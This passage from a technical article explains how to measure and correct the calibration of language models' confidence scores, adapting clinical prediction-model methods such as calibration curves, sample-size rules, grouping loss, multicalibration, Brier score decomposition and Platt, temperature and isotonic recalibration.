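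Another option is to ask for confidence on a different scale. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 0 to 20, GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU was 0.054 with groups of equal width and 0.048 with groups of equal size, a difference of 0.006, compared with 0.031 on the 0–100 scale. Token probabilities vary continuously, so they suit smooth curves better than stated numbers do, except where they crowd together near 100%.

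### How many answers a curve needs

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* (Riley, Snell and colleagues, 2024) cites two rules of thumb for testing a clinical model. Estimating the slope or the AUROC takes at least 100 patients with the event and 100 without it, and drawing a calibration curve takes at least 200 of each. For a language model, a curve would therefore take at least 200 right answers and 200 wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time has to answer about 4,000 questions to make 200 mistakes. GPT-5.2 made about 150 mistakes on its 1,000 MMLU questions, fewer than the rule requires.

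Rules of thumb for sample size are crude. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) simulated tests of many sizes and found that precise estimates of calibration often need more than 200 events and 200 non-events. Precision depends on how widely the predictions are spread as well as on the number of events. They recommend simulating the planned study instead of relying on a rule. The researcher assumes a distribution of predictions, generates outcomes, calculates the measures, repeats this several hundred times, and enlarges the sample until the confidence intervals are narrow enough.

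Riley and colleagues work through such a calculation, with formulas in place of most of the simulation, for a model that predicts whether adults in hospital with covid-19 will get worse, as about 43% do. To get a 95% interval for the slope no wider than 0.3, they needed 949 patients, 408 of them with the event. Their target for the ratio of observed to expected events needed only 423 patients, and their target for the AUROC only 347.

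To see how those sample sizes affect a calibration curve, they simulated repeated studies of a perfectly calibrated model and drew all the curves on one plot. Every departure from the diagonal was due to chance.

| Patients | Patients with the event | Spread of the curves at most predicted risks |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20–25 points |
| 466 | 200 | 15–20 points |
| 949 | 408 | 5–15 points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5–10 points |

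With 100 patients, the observed risk on the curves ranged from about 60% to 100% at a predicted risk of 90%. Riley and colleagues consider 949 patients a sensible compromise, because more than doubling that number narrows the range only a little.

A language model can need far more answers than this, because its confidences are often close together. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model states 90% on half its answers and 95% on the other half. The slope is the difference between the two accuracies divided by the difference between the two confidences, both in log-odds. The confidences differ by only 0.75, and dividing by such a small number magnifies any chance error in the accuracies. An interval for the slope no wider than 0.3 requires about 20,000 answers. If the model stated 60% and 95% instead, about 1,300 would be enough.

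The dots on a calibration curve need fewer answers. If a model is right about 90% of the time at a given stated confidence, roughly 380 answers at that confidence are enough to estimate its accuracy to within three percentage points.

### Why small tests inflate the ECE

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 200 questions, all with about 70% confidence, and an analyst sorts the answers into ten groups of 20. On average, 14 answers in a group are right, but 12 or 16 is common. The standard deviation of a group's accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3/20) ≈ 0.10. For a bell-shaped distribution, the average absolute deviation is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, or 0.08 here. The ECE averages the absolute gaps between accuracy and confidence, so it comes out near 0.08 even though the model is perfectly calibrated. With 2,000 questions in ten groups of 200, the standard deviation is 0.032 and the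 ECE is still near 0.03.

For a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences are all close to p, with groups of equal size, the ECE that arises from chance alone is

chance ECE ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1−p) × number of groups / number of answers)

Collecting ten times as many answers therefore cuts the bias to about a third of its size, while using twice as many groups raises it by about 40%. The ICI has the same problem, because it also counts chance wiggles in the curve as distance from the predictions.

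An analyst can check for this by simulation, keeping the model's confidences, randomly marking each answer right with a probability equal to its confidence, and computing the ECE. Repeating this a thousand times shows which ECE values a perfectly calibrated model would typically produce on this test. If the observed ECE falls within that typical range, it is not evidence of miscalibration.

Another remedy is to square the gaps and subtract the part due to chance. In the example with 200 questions, chance adds 0.21/20 = 0.0105 to the average squared gap, and the correction subtracts that amount on average. Berta and colleagues found that the median of this debiased measure was 0.97 times the true value. The correction works only for squared gaps, so a reader can't compare the result directly with an ordinary ECE.

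### Answers that are not independent

All of these calculations assume that answers are independent, which is often untrue of benchmarks. If ten questions are about the same passage, a model that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Repeated samples of one question can be even more alike. If a model gives identical answers on every run, asking it 200 questions ten times each produces 2,000 answers, but the chance ECE in the example above would still be about 0.08.

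A standard formula gives the effective number of answers:

effective number = answers / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of answers from each source and r is the correlation between them. For 1,000 answers about 100 passages with a correlation of 0.15, the effective number is 1,000/2.35, or about 430. For ten runs of 100 questions with a correlation of 0.6, it is about 160. Repeated runs help measure a model's expected accuracy on those questions, but they provide little information about its accuracy on others.

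Patients from the same hospital raise the same difficulty, and pooling data from several hospitals can hide differences between them. In the combined data, the IDIOM model's average prediction almost matched the share of patients who had cancer. But it predicted 8.5% on average in Oxford, where 7.7% of patients had cancer, and 5.5% in Sheffield, where 7.6% did.

Barreñada and colleagues developed methods for drawing calibration curves from such clustered data and illustrated them with the ADNEX model on 2,489 patients from 17 hospitals. One method fits a separate curve for each hospital and averages the curves at 100 points along the scale, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Another fits a single statistical model with a shared curve and a deviation for each hospital, which stabilizes the curves of small hospitals. A simpler method averages the hospitals' results within each tenth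 of predicted risk.

Besides an average curve, these methods produce a prediction interval, the range in which a new hospital's curve should lie. In simulations, the best clustered methods came considerably closer to the true curve of an average hospital than an ordinary curve that did not account for hospital. The prediction intervals from the averaged spline curves contained the truth the intended 95% of the time overall, but did worse at extreme risks.

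For a language model, the counterpart of a hospital could be a question set, a subject or a source text. When GPT-5.2 stated a confidence of 95 in Dai and Wang's tests, it was right 89% of the time on MMLU, 85% on the mathematics problems of GSM8K and 81% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The average of 85% matches the GSM8K result but is four points too low for MMLU and four points too high for TruthfulQA.

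The methods of Barreñada and colleagues are harder to apply to repeated samples, because a separate curve can't be fitted to ten runs of one question at nearly the same confidence. A practical alternative is to resample whole questions, each with all its runs, when calculating confidence intervals.

### Sorting models into the four levels

The hierarchy from mean to strong calibration has no numerical cut-offs. For *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) chose cut-offs and registered them publicly in October 2026, before running a large simulation. Each level in the table includes the requirements of the levels above it.

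| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Mean | Average prediction within 1 percentage point of the average true risk |
| Weak | Intercept within 0.1 of 0, and slope within 0.1 of 1 |
| Moderate | ICI of at most 0.015 |
| Strong (approximately) | E90 of at most 0.03 |

For rare events (a 3% rate), Ebrahim multiplied the limits on the probability scale by 0.3. By these rules, Model D is weakly calibrated, but its ICI of 0.10 is far too high for moderate calibration. The last level is less strict than its name suggests, because E90 measures distances from a curve that averages over all patients with the same prediction.

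Ebrahim simulated patients with known true risks, like the known probabilities in LifeEval, and compared several ways of building a clinical model. Three were tabular foundation models, large neural networks trained in advance on simulated tables. They take patient data as a prompt and return risks for new patients. They were compared mainly with a form of logistic regression designed to stay stable when events are few. Each method built its predictions from data on 200, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 patients, so these sizes are not advice on how many patients a test needs. The test sets had 1,000 patients, or 3,334 when events were rare.

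Ebrahim counted a sample size as sufficient if at least 80% of the simulated samples of that size produced a model with the required level of calibration. With 3,000 patients and event rates of 3% and 10%, no method met that standard even for weak calibration. At an event rate of 30%, a few methods narrowly met it for some kinds of data. Only the foundation model TabPFN-3.5 met it for moderate calibration, and only for one kind of data. The next table shows the share of 3,000-patient samples that produced a weakly calibrated model.

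| Method | 3% event rate | 10% event rate | 30% event rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | 35–50% | 63–78% | 75–83% |
| TabICLv2 | 1–3% | 8–13% | 29–39% |

TabICLv2 did worse largely because one of its default settings makes the probabilities more extreme. With a neutral setting, its share at the 10% event rate rose to between 62% and 71%.

Nearly every method and kind of data therefore needed more than 3,000 patients, though that number depends heavily on the cut-offs. A widely used formula for planning the development of clinical models aims for an expected slope of about 0.9, which is right at the edge of Ebrahim's weak level, so we should expect many models built to that formula to fail.

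In the simulation, the ICI was between 0.0008 and 0.0041 even when the predictions were the true risks, because the loess smoother could not follow the true relationship perfectly. A joint test of the intercept and slope detected miscalibration only about 40% of the time when a model's true ICI was 0.01, and about 98% of the time when it was 0.05. Most of the miscalibration in these simulations evidently affected the intercept or the slope. The test would not detect miscalibration like model D's with any number of answers.

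## Good calibration that does not tell right answers from wrong ones

A language model can have an ECE of exactly 0 and still not help its users decide which answers to trust. Suppose another invented model, Model F, answers 1,000 questions, states 70% confidence on every one and gets 700 right. Its mean gap and calibration intercept are both 0, and its calibration plot is a single dot on the diagonal. Its ECE is 0 with any number of groups, because answers with the same confidence always fall in the same group. The only hint of the problem is that an analyst can't compute a calibration slope when the confidences don't vary.

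Model F's AUROC shows the problem. It is 0.5, because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied in confidence, and each tie counts as half.

Suppose 500 of the questions are about geography and 500 are about case law. Model F gets 425 of the geography questions right (85%) and 275 of the legal ones (55%). Its 70% confidence is therefore 15 points too low on geography and 15 points too high on law. A lawyer who relied on it would expect 30 wrong answers per 100 legal questions and get 45.

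In earlier examples, the analyst found errors that cancelled within a group by using narrower groups. Here the two subjects have the same confidence, so neither narrower groups nor a flexible curve can separate them, and the analyst has to know something about the questions themselves. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives a similar example, in which a perfectly calibrated model is underconfident about US state capitals and overconfident about citations to the mathematical literature.

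### Strong calibration

Model F is moderately calibrated because 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It is not strongly calibrated, because that would require the right probability for every combination of characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration utopian in their 2016 paper on the four levels of calibration. A strongly calibrated model would need the correct mathematical form, which nobody knows and which may not exist. It would also need exact coefficients, although these are estimated from limited data, and would have to include every curved relationship and every interaction between characteristics. Errors in measuring patients make this harder because they can differ between hospitals.

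Even testing for strong calibration is rarely feasible. Van Calster and colleagues simulated patients with four characteristics that could each take three values, giving 81 combinations. In a test on 100 patients, many combinations contained only one patient, so their event rate had to be 0% or 100%. When the researchers built the model on 10,000 patients and tested it on another 10,000, the event rates still did not match the predictions for each combination. They matched almost perfectly when the researchers used ten million patients for each step.

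A language model receives the whole text of the question, so it has information about the subject. This weakens one possible defense of Model F, which is that strong calibration by definition concerns only the characteristics a model uses, and a constant confidence uses none.

The workable substitute is to draw a separate calibration curve for each of a few subgroups. For ADNEX, the ovarian cancer model, Van Calster and colleagues draw one curve for women before menopause and another for women after it. Subgroups can also be based on characteristics the model doesn't use, for example to check whether its risk estimates are fair to a minority. Each further split leaves fewer cases per curve. The rule of thumb is 200 right and 200 wrong answers per curve, so a curve for geography alone would take more than 1,300 questions if the model is right 85% of the time.

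A language model's calibration can vary with the language of the question. Zhou and colleagues found systematic differences between English and other languages in eight model families. Calibration can also vary with the number of correct answers a question has. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 12,000 factual questions that differ in this number. Across 15 methods of estimating confidence, accuracy rose with the number of correct answers while confidence fell. For example, a model asked to name a moon of Jupiter might answer Io, Europa and Ganymede on three runs. All three are right, but a method that measures confidence by agreement between runs would report low confidence. An average over questions with one correct answer and questions with several can hide this problem.

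### Grouping loss

Grouping loss measures how much the true probabilities vary among cases with the same stated probability. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, illustrate it with a calibrated model that gives a group of patients a 60% risk of cancer. Everyone in one subgroup has cancer, compared with 20% of another. For the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, the definition is

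grouping loss = average of (true probability − accuracy at that confidence)²

If Model F has an 85% chance of answering each geography question correctly and a 55% chance for each legal question, its grouping loss is 0.15² = 0.0225. In the cancer example, with subgroups of equal size, the loss is 0.4² = 0.16.

Nobody knows the true probability for each case, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They divide the cases at each confidence level into regions with similar characteristics and measure how much event rates differ between regions. This method misses variation within a region. Suppose Model F gets all its questions about capitals right but only 70% of those about rivers, and each topic makes up half of the geography questions. Its grouping loss is then 0.034, but comparing only geography with law would still give 0.0225.

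For language models, the grouping loss also depends on whether answers vary between runs. If Model F always gives the same answer to the same question, each question's true probability of a correct answer is either 0 or 1, and the grouping loss is 0.21. In principle, better confidence scores could remove all of that loss. If the answers vary by chance, part of the error is unavoidable.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found grouping loss in widely used image and language networks, especially on data that differed from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) reports substantial grouping loss in the confidence of language models too. Calibration differed between questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The study used a decision tree to search for subgroups with similar errors, which can find problems that researchers had not thought to check for.

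### Multicalibration

Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection. The groups can overlap, so one question might count as legal, French and long. With a few broad groups, multicalibration is only slightly stricter than moderate calibration. If every question were its own group, it would amount to strong calibration.

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give a precise version. Within a group, they square the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level and average the squares, weighted by the number of answers. A model is approximately multicalibrated if, for every group,

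average squared gap ≤ α / group's share of all answers

where α is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. Model F has an average squared gap of 0.0225 in each subject, and each subject makes up half the answers, so it meets the condition only if α is at least 0.011.

The same tolerance would allow any error in a group that makes up 1% of the answers, because the limit on the squared gap would be above 1, the largest value it can take. A small group in which errors are dangerous, such as questions about drug doses, therefore needs a separate check.

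A simple algorithm can make a model's confidence multicalibrated. At each step it finds the combination of group and confidence level with the largest squared gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by its share of the answers, and replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy. For Model F, one step changes 70% to 85% on geography and another changes it to 55% on law. Each step lowers the Brier score by about 0.011, and together they lower it from 0.21 to 0.1875.

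Multicalibration guarantees calibration only for the chosen groups. Fedorova and colleagues multicalibrated confidence scores by topic for answers from Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Among computer-security answers with 70–80% confidence, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy 74.7%. They then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers. Accuracy was 50.0% when it had and 90.6% when it had not. Average confidence was about 76% in both groups, so a user could not have told from the confidence scores which answers were less reliable.

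That example may not be typical, but the overall results agree with it. Another language model labelled features of the reasoning, such as expressed uncertainty or a check of an earlier step. Adding groups based on these labels cut the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% on four question sets, compared with using topics alone, while calibration by topic stayed about the same. Fedorova and colleagues also prove that extra groups can improve the score only if they provide information about the errors that the existing groups don't provide.

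### The Brier score and its parts

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level. Despite the name, lower is better, and 0 means perfect moderate calibration. Resolution is the average squared distance between the accuracy at each confidence level and the overall accuracy. It is high if the confidence separates answers that are usually right from answers that are usually wrong. Uncertainty is overall accuracy × (1 − overall accuracy), which doesn't depend on the confidence.

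For Model F, reliability is 0 because the calibration is perfect. Resolution is also 0, because the accuracy at the model's only confidence level equals the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the Brier score is 0.21.

Two more invented models give the same answers as Model F and differ only in their stated confidence. Model G's confidence is 85% on geography and 55% on law. Model H's confidence is 90% on each of the 700 right answers and 60% on each of the 300 wrong ones.

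| Model | ECE | AUROC | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.2100 |
| G | 0 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| H | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.1150 | 0.2100 | 0.1150 |

The ECE doesn't distinguish F from G, and it ranks H last, even though H is the most useful of the three. A user who learned that the answers H gives with 90% confidence are right and those it gives with 60% confidence are wrong could sort all 1,000 answers into right and wrong. The Brier score ranks H first because H's higher resolution outweighs its poor calibration.

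The variance of the true probabilities is the sum of resolution, the part that the confidence captures, and grouping loss, the part it misses. If the true probabilities differ only between the two subjects, this variance is 0.0225. All of it is grouping loss for Model F and resolution for Model G.

The Brier score can also mislead when language models differ in accuracy. A model that states 95% on every question and gets 95% right has a Brier score of 0.0475, well below Model H's, although its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers. Its score is lower because its uncertainty is lower. The scaled Brier score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the Brier score to the uncertainty, corrects for this. It is 0 for the constant model and 0.45 for Model H.

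### Stated confidence and agreement between answers

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the same reversal in real models. They tested five versions of Qwen2.5, an older family of small open-weight models, on factual questions and mathematics problems. They compared three sources of confidence:

- Stated confidence, which the model chose from five labels between "certain" and "no idea".
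- An internal probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity before the model answers.
- Agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question.

All three were available for 842 test questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly.

| Source of confidence | ECE (15 groups) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
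| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score, and agreement had the reverse. Agreement had twice the resolution of stated confidence, which more than made up for its poorer calibration. Always stating 28% confidence would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improved on that score by 15% and agreement by 28%.

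The stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy, much like Model F. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, it never exceeded 50%. Ghosh and colleagues had recalibrated the confidence separately for each combination, and recalibrating a weak signal pulls it towards the average, so the caution came from the recalibration rather than the models. When they asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher.

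The separate recalibration probably also inflates the resolution of stated confidence. After recalibration, the confidence can reflect how hard each question set was for each model, even if the stated confidence contains little information about individual questions. If all three sources gained equally from this, the advantage of agreement within a single question set would be larger than two to one.

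Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. The rank correlation between confidence given as a number and confidence given as one of five labels was only 0.13. In another version, the models could answer or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for a pass. Answering therefore raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

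The comparison covers only 10 of the study's 30 combinations, and larger models' stated confidence may be more informative. Agreement also takes about ten times as much computation.

### When training improves only the ECE

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately, but a lower ECE afterwards doesn't prove that the model has learned to recognise its mistakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, studied three small reasoning models. Before any such training, the models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of responses, and their stated confidence clustered at a few high values whether the answer was right or wrong.

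They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, by reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A response earned one point for a right answer, minus the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome. That penalty is the Brier score, so it rewards resolution as well as calibration. The ECE fell during training, but the AUROC did not rise. The model had shifted among the few confidence values it used most until its average confidence was closer to its accuracy.

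This happens because this kind of training can only reinforce confidence values that the model produces. Wang and colleagues prove that the push towards or away from a value is proportional to how often the model produces it. If a model states 30% confidence on one response in a thousand, it has almost no chance to learn that 30% would earn a higher reward on hard questions. After training, the model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

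Their remedy is to train the model on a wide range of confidence values before reinforcement learning begins. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and that response's score, which is 100% if it is right and 0% if it is wrong. If the model solves a problem in 60% of attempts, the target is 80% for a right response and 30% for a wrong one. The targets still average 60%, but they also teach the model to tell its good attempts from its bad ones. Across 16 question sets, this step improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried.

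### What the clinical standard asks for beside the calibration plot

STRATOS recommends reporting the AUROC and a plot of predictions by outcome alongside a calibration plot. In its guidance, Van Calster and colleagues explain that poor calibration may require adjusting the probabilities, while poor discrimination suggests that the model needs better predictors. Adjusting the probabilities without changing their order cannot raise the AUROC. Model F therefore needs new information about its answers, such as the subject of the question or the agreement between samples.

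The plot of predictions by outcome shows separate distributions for cases with and without the event. For ADNEX, most women with benign tumours had predicted risks close to zero, while women with malignant tumours had moderate to high risks that were more spread out. The AUROC can't show where these risks lie or how spread out they are. A language model that gave 96% confidence to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but the plot would show that the two groups were only one percentage point apart. For Model F, the two distributions would be identical spikes at 70%. Plots of this kind showed Wang and colleagues that their three reasoning models gave wrong answers nearly the same high confidence as right ones.

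Discrimination is a separate property from calibration, so a calibration measure is not at fault for missing it, and an ECE of 0 is the correct result for Model F. Its 70% also tells the user how often the model is right overall. But researchers often use the ECE to decide which source of confidence is best, and a low ECE can mislead them because it does not show whether the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Anyone can get a nearly perfect ECE by measuring a model's accuracy on a sample of questions and attaching that number to every later answer of the same kind.

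*Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) gives a real example. It compares several ways of estimating GPT-4.1-mini's confidence on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| APRICOT, a network that predicts correctness from the text | 0.011 | 0.504 |
| Stated confidence after rescaling | 0.015 | 0.703 |
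| A classifier that combines several signals | 0.028 | 0.762 |
| Stated confidence | 0.330 | 0.703 |

Among the top three, the order by ECE is the reverse of the order by AUROC. APRICOT had the best ECE but was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its good ECE here was probably luck, since its ECE ranged from 0.148 to 0.966 on the other 11 combinations of GPT-4.1 model and question set. Mbacke and colleagues had not tuned APRICOT for each task, so the comparison may be unfair to it. But a reader who saw only the ECE column for this question set would have chosen it over the classifier, which had an ECE only 0.017 higher and was much better at identifying wrong answers.

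## Correcting confidence with outcome data

Recalibration uses outcome data to adjust a model's probabilities without changing the model itself. Mbacke and colleagues did this when they rescaled GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence. Medical statisticians treat recalibration as one of the simpler forms of model updating, and they make more extensive changes only when the data justify them.

### From a new intercept to a new model

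Binuya, Engelhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, reviewed 70 papers that advise researchers on testing and updating models. The mildest update they describe shifts the intercept:

new log-odds = a + old log-odds

This corrects predictions that are too high or too low on average, for example in a hospital where the disease is more common than the model's predictors can explain. The next step also changes the slope:

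new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Statisticians call this logistic recalibration. The analyst fits Cox's regression as before, but uses the fitted line to correct the predictions as well as to diagnose them.

Neither step changes how much each predictor counts relative to the others. If age matters more in the new hospital and a blood test matters less, the analyst has to refit the model, estimating every coefficient again. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* gives the same reason for refitting and repeats an older rule that researchers should measure the original model's performance in the new data before changing it. The heart disease model that overestimated risk in Innsbruck also made predictions that were too extreme, and it needed refitting. Van Calster and colleagues show that refitting it on the Austrian patients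 brought its calibration curve closer to the diagonal.

Above refitting, Binuya and colleagues place model extension, which adds predictors that the original model lacked.

### How much data each step needs

Refitting can correct more faults than a new intercept can, but it discards what earlier patients showed about the predictors. With few new patients, the new coefficients will partly reflect chance. Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues (2017), in *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method*, let the data decide how far to go. Their procedure uses likelihood ratio tests, which measure whether a more flexible model fits the outcomes better than chance would explain. At the usual 5% level, it works like this:

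1. Compare the refitted model with the original. If the difference is not significant, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with the intercept shift. If the difference is not significant, shift the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refitted model with logistic recalibration. If the difference is not significant, recalibrate. If it is significant, refit.

Running several separate tests would raise the chance of an unnecessary update. In simulations, this sequence kept that chance between 5% and 8%.

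One example is a model that predicts whether a prostate cancer is indolent, meaning slow-growing and unlikely to do harm. Its developers used data from 409 hospital patients, 20% of whom had indolent cancer. Among 278 men whose cancers were found in a Dutch screening study, 49% had indolent cancer. The model's predictions for these men were far too low, with a calibration intercept of 2.58, but the spread of the predictions was right, with a slope of 1.01. Adding 2.58 to the log-odds raises a predicted probability of 10% to 59%.

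The refitted model fit much better than the original (a test statistic of 326 with 8 degrees of freedom) but not significantly better than the original with a new intercept (7.3 with 7 degrees of freedom, P = 0.40), so the procedure selected the new intercept. Refitting would have changed the coefficient for one biopsy grade from −0.30 to +0.37, reversing its effect. Vergouwe and colleagues estimated that the refitted model would have a slope of 0.86 in new patients, or 0.76 if refitted on only the first 100 men, so refitting would have made well-spread predictions too extreme.

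In their other two examples, the procedure chose refitting. One model predicted death after a brain injury and had a slope of 1.25 in 822 new patients. The other predicted serious infection in feverish children, and the researchers updated it with data on 2,019 children. Refitting raised the AUROC by only about 0.01 in each case. When Vergouwe and colleagues repeated the procedure on small random samples of the same children, it kept the original model 65% of the time. The right update therefore depends on how much data there is as well as on what is wrong with the model. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that the procedure, applied repeatedly over time, led to fewer updates than always recalibrating or always refitting.

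A language model has no short list of coefficients to refit, but an analyst can run the same tests with logistic recalibration as the most extensive correction. Model A's confidence, for example, is ten points too high at both of its levels. With all 1,000 answers, the first test gives a statistic of 41.8 with 2 degrees of freedom, so the confidence needs correcting. Logistic recalibration then fits no better than an intercept shift, so the analyst shifts the intercept. With 80 answers and the same percentages right, the first test gives a statistic of 3.3 and a P value of 0.19, so the analyst leaves the confidence alone. Detecting the fault would take about 145 answers, so a decision to leave the confidence alone may mean only that there were too few answers.

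### The same steps in machine learning

Machine learning researchers developed similar corrections under other names.

| Clinical update | Machine learning counterpart | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept alone | No common name | 1 |
| Slope alone, rarely used | Temperature scaling | 1 |
| Intercept and slope | Platt scaling of the log-odds | 2 |
| Flexible recalibration curve | Isotonic regression | Depends on the data |
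| Refitted model | Retraining or fine-tuning | Often millions or more |

John Platt proposed Platt scaling in 1999 for a type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. The method fits a logistic regression of the outcome on the score. If the score is the log-odds of a stated probability, Platt scaling and logistic recalibration are the same calculation. Van Calster and colleagues point out the similarity in the STRATOS guidance.

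Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T, the temperature, so it is logistic recalibration with an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1/T. A temperature above 1 moves all probabilities towards 50%, and a temperature below 1 moves them away from it. With T = 2, a confidence of 90% becomes 75% and a confidence of 10% becomes 25%.

The method behaves differently in the networks Guo and colleagues studied, which choose between several categories. The temperature acts on the scores of all the categories at once, and a high temperature pulls their probabilities towards equality, so with four categories the network's confidence in its choice can fall as low as 25%. A single stated confidence comes without scores for the other answers, so a high temperature can pull it only as far as 50%.

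Isotonic regression assumes only that accuracy should not fall as confidence rises. The analyst sorts the answers by confidence and calculates the accuracy at each level. Wherever a higher level has lower accuracy than the one below it, the analyst merges the two and gives both their combined accuracy, repeating this until accuracy never falls from one level to the next. For example, if a model is right on 75 of 100 answers at 80% confidence and on 70 of 100 at 90%, the analyst corrects both confidences to 72.5%. Platt and temperature scaling require the analyst to replace confidences of 100% first, but isotonic regression doesn't because it uses no log-odds.

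Binuya and colleagues found no guidance on updating deep neural networks, so the clinical literature gives little help with the last row of the table.

### Which correction repairs which model

The next table gives the ECE of the four invented models after each correction. Each model had an ECE of 0.10 before correction. The analyst here fits and scores each correction on the same 1,000 answers.

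| Model | Intercept shift | Temperature scaling | Logistic recalibration | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.08 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Models B and C already have the right average confidence, so shifting the intercept does not help them. B needs a temperature of 3.08, which moves its probabilities toward 50%, so 65% becomes 55%. C needs a temperature of 0.32, which moves its probabilities away from 50%, so 55% becomes 65%.

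Temperature scaling can't correct Model A, because a single temperature moves all confidences toward 50% or all of them away from it. Model A's 65% should move toward 50%, to 55%, but its 45% should move away, to 35%. The best-fitting temperature, about 1.7, lowers 65% to 59% but also raises 45% to 47%, so the lower confidence is now 12 points too high instead of ten.

Logistic recalibration does not change Model D, because D already has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Isotonic regression corrects its confidence levels by changing both 30% and 50% to 40%, and 70% to 80%. Merging the two lower levels loses nothing here, since the model was right equally often at both.

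None of these methods can help Model F, which states 70% on every question, because they use only the stated confidence. The analyst would have to add the question's subject as a predictor, which clinical researchers call model extension.

### Small language models and the 50% barrier

Real models run into the barrier at 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, August 2026) tested 11 open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA. For each of the 22 model-test pairs, Shen fitted the corrections on 200 questions and measured the result on the remaining 1,271 for ARC-Challenge or 617 for TruthfulQA.

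The median stated confidence was between 80% and 100% in every combination, whatever the model's size. Larger models did not state lower confidence, but they were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to that range. The smallest models were often right on only a quarter of the questions.

Shen proves that no temperature can calibrate a model whose confidence is always above 50% and whose accuracy is below 50%. The corrected confidences stay above 50% at any temperature, and the ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so it always exceeds 50% minus the accuracy. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, which got 22.4% of the TruthfulQA questions right, this lower limit is 0.276, and temperature scaling brought the ECE to 0.283. In eight of the 22 combinations, the search for the best temperature reached Shen's maximum of 100.

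| Model and test | AUROC | Accuracy | ECE as stated | After temperature scaling | After Platt scaling | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-1B, ARC | 0.516 | 25.5% | 0.687 | 0.262 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.283 | 0.060 | 0.050 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, ARC | 0.522 | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.168 | 0.022 | 0.019 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 0.579 | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
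| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 0.655 | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.028 |

Platt scaling has an intercept, so it can move confidence across 50%, and the first three rows show how much that helps. But temperature scaling had a lower ECE than Platt scaling in six of the 22 combinations, mostly by a small margin, although Shen writes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression beat temperature scaling throughout.

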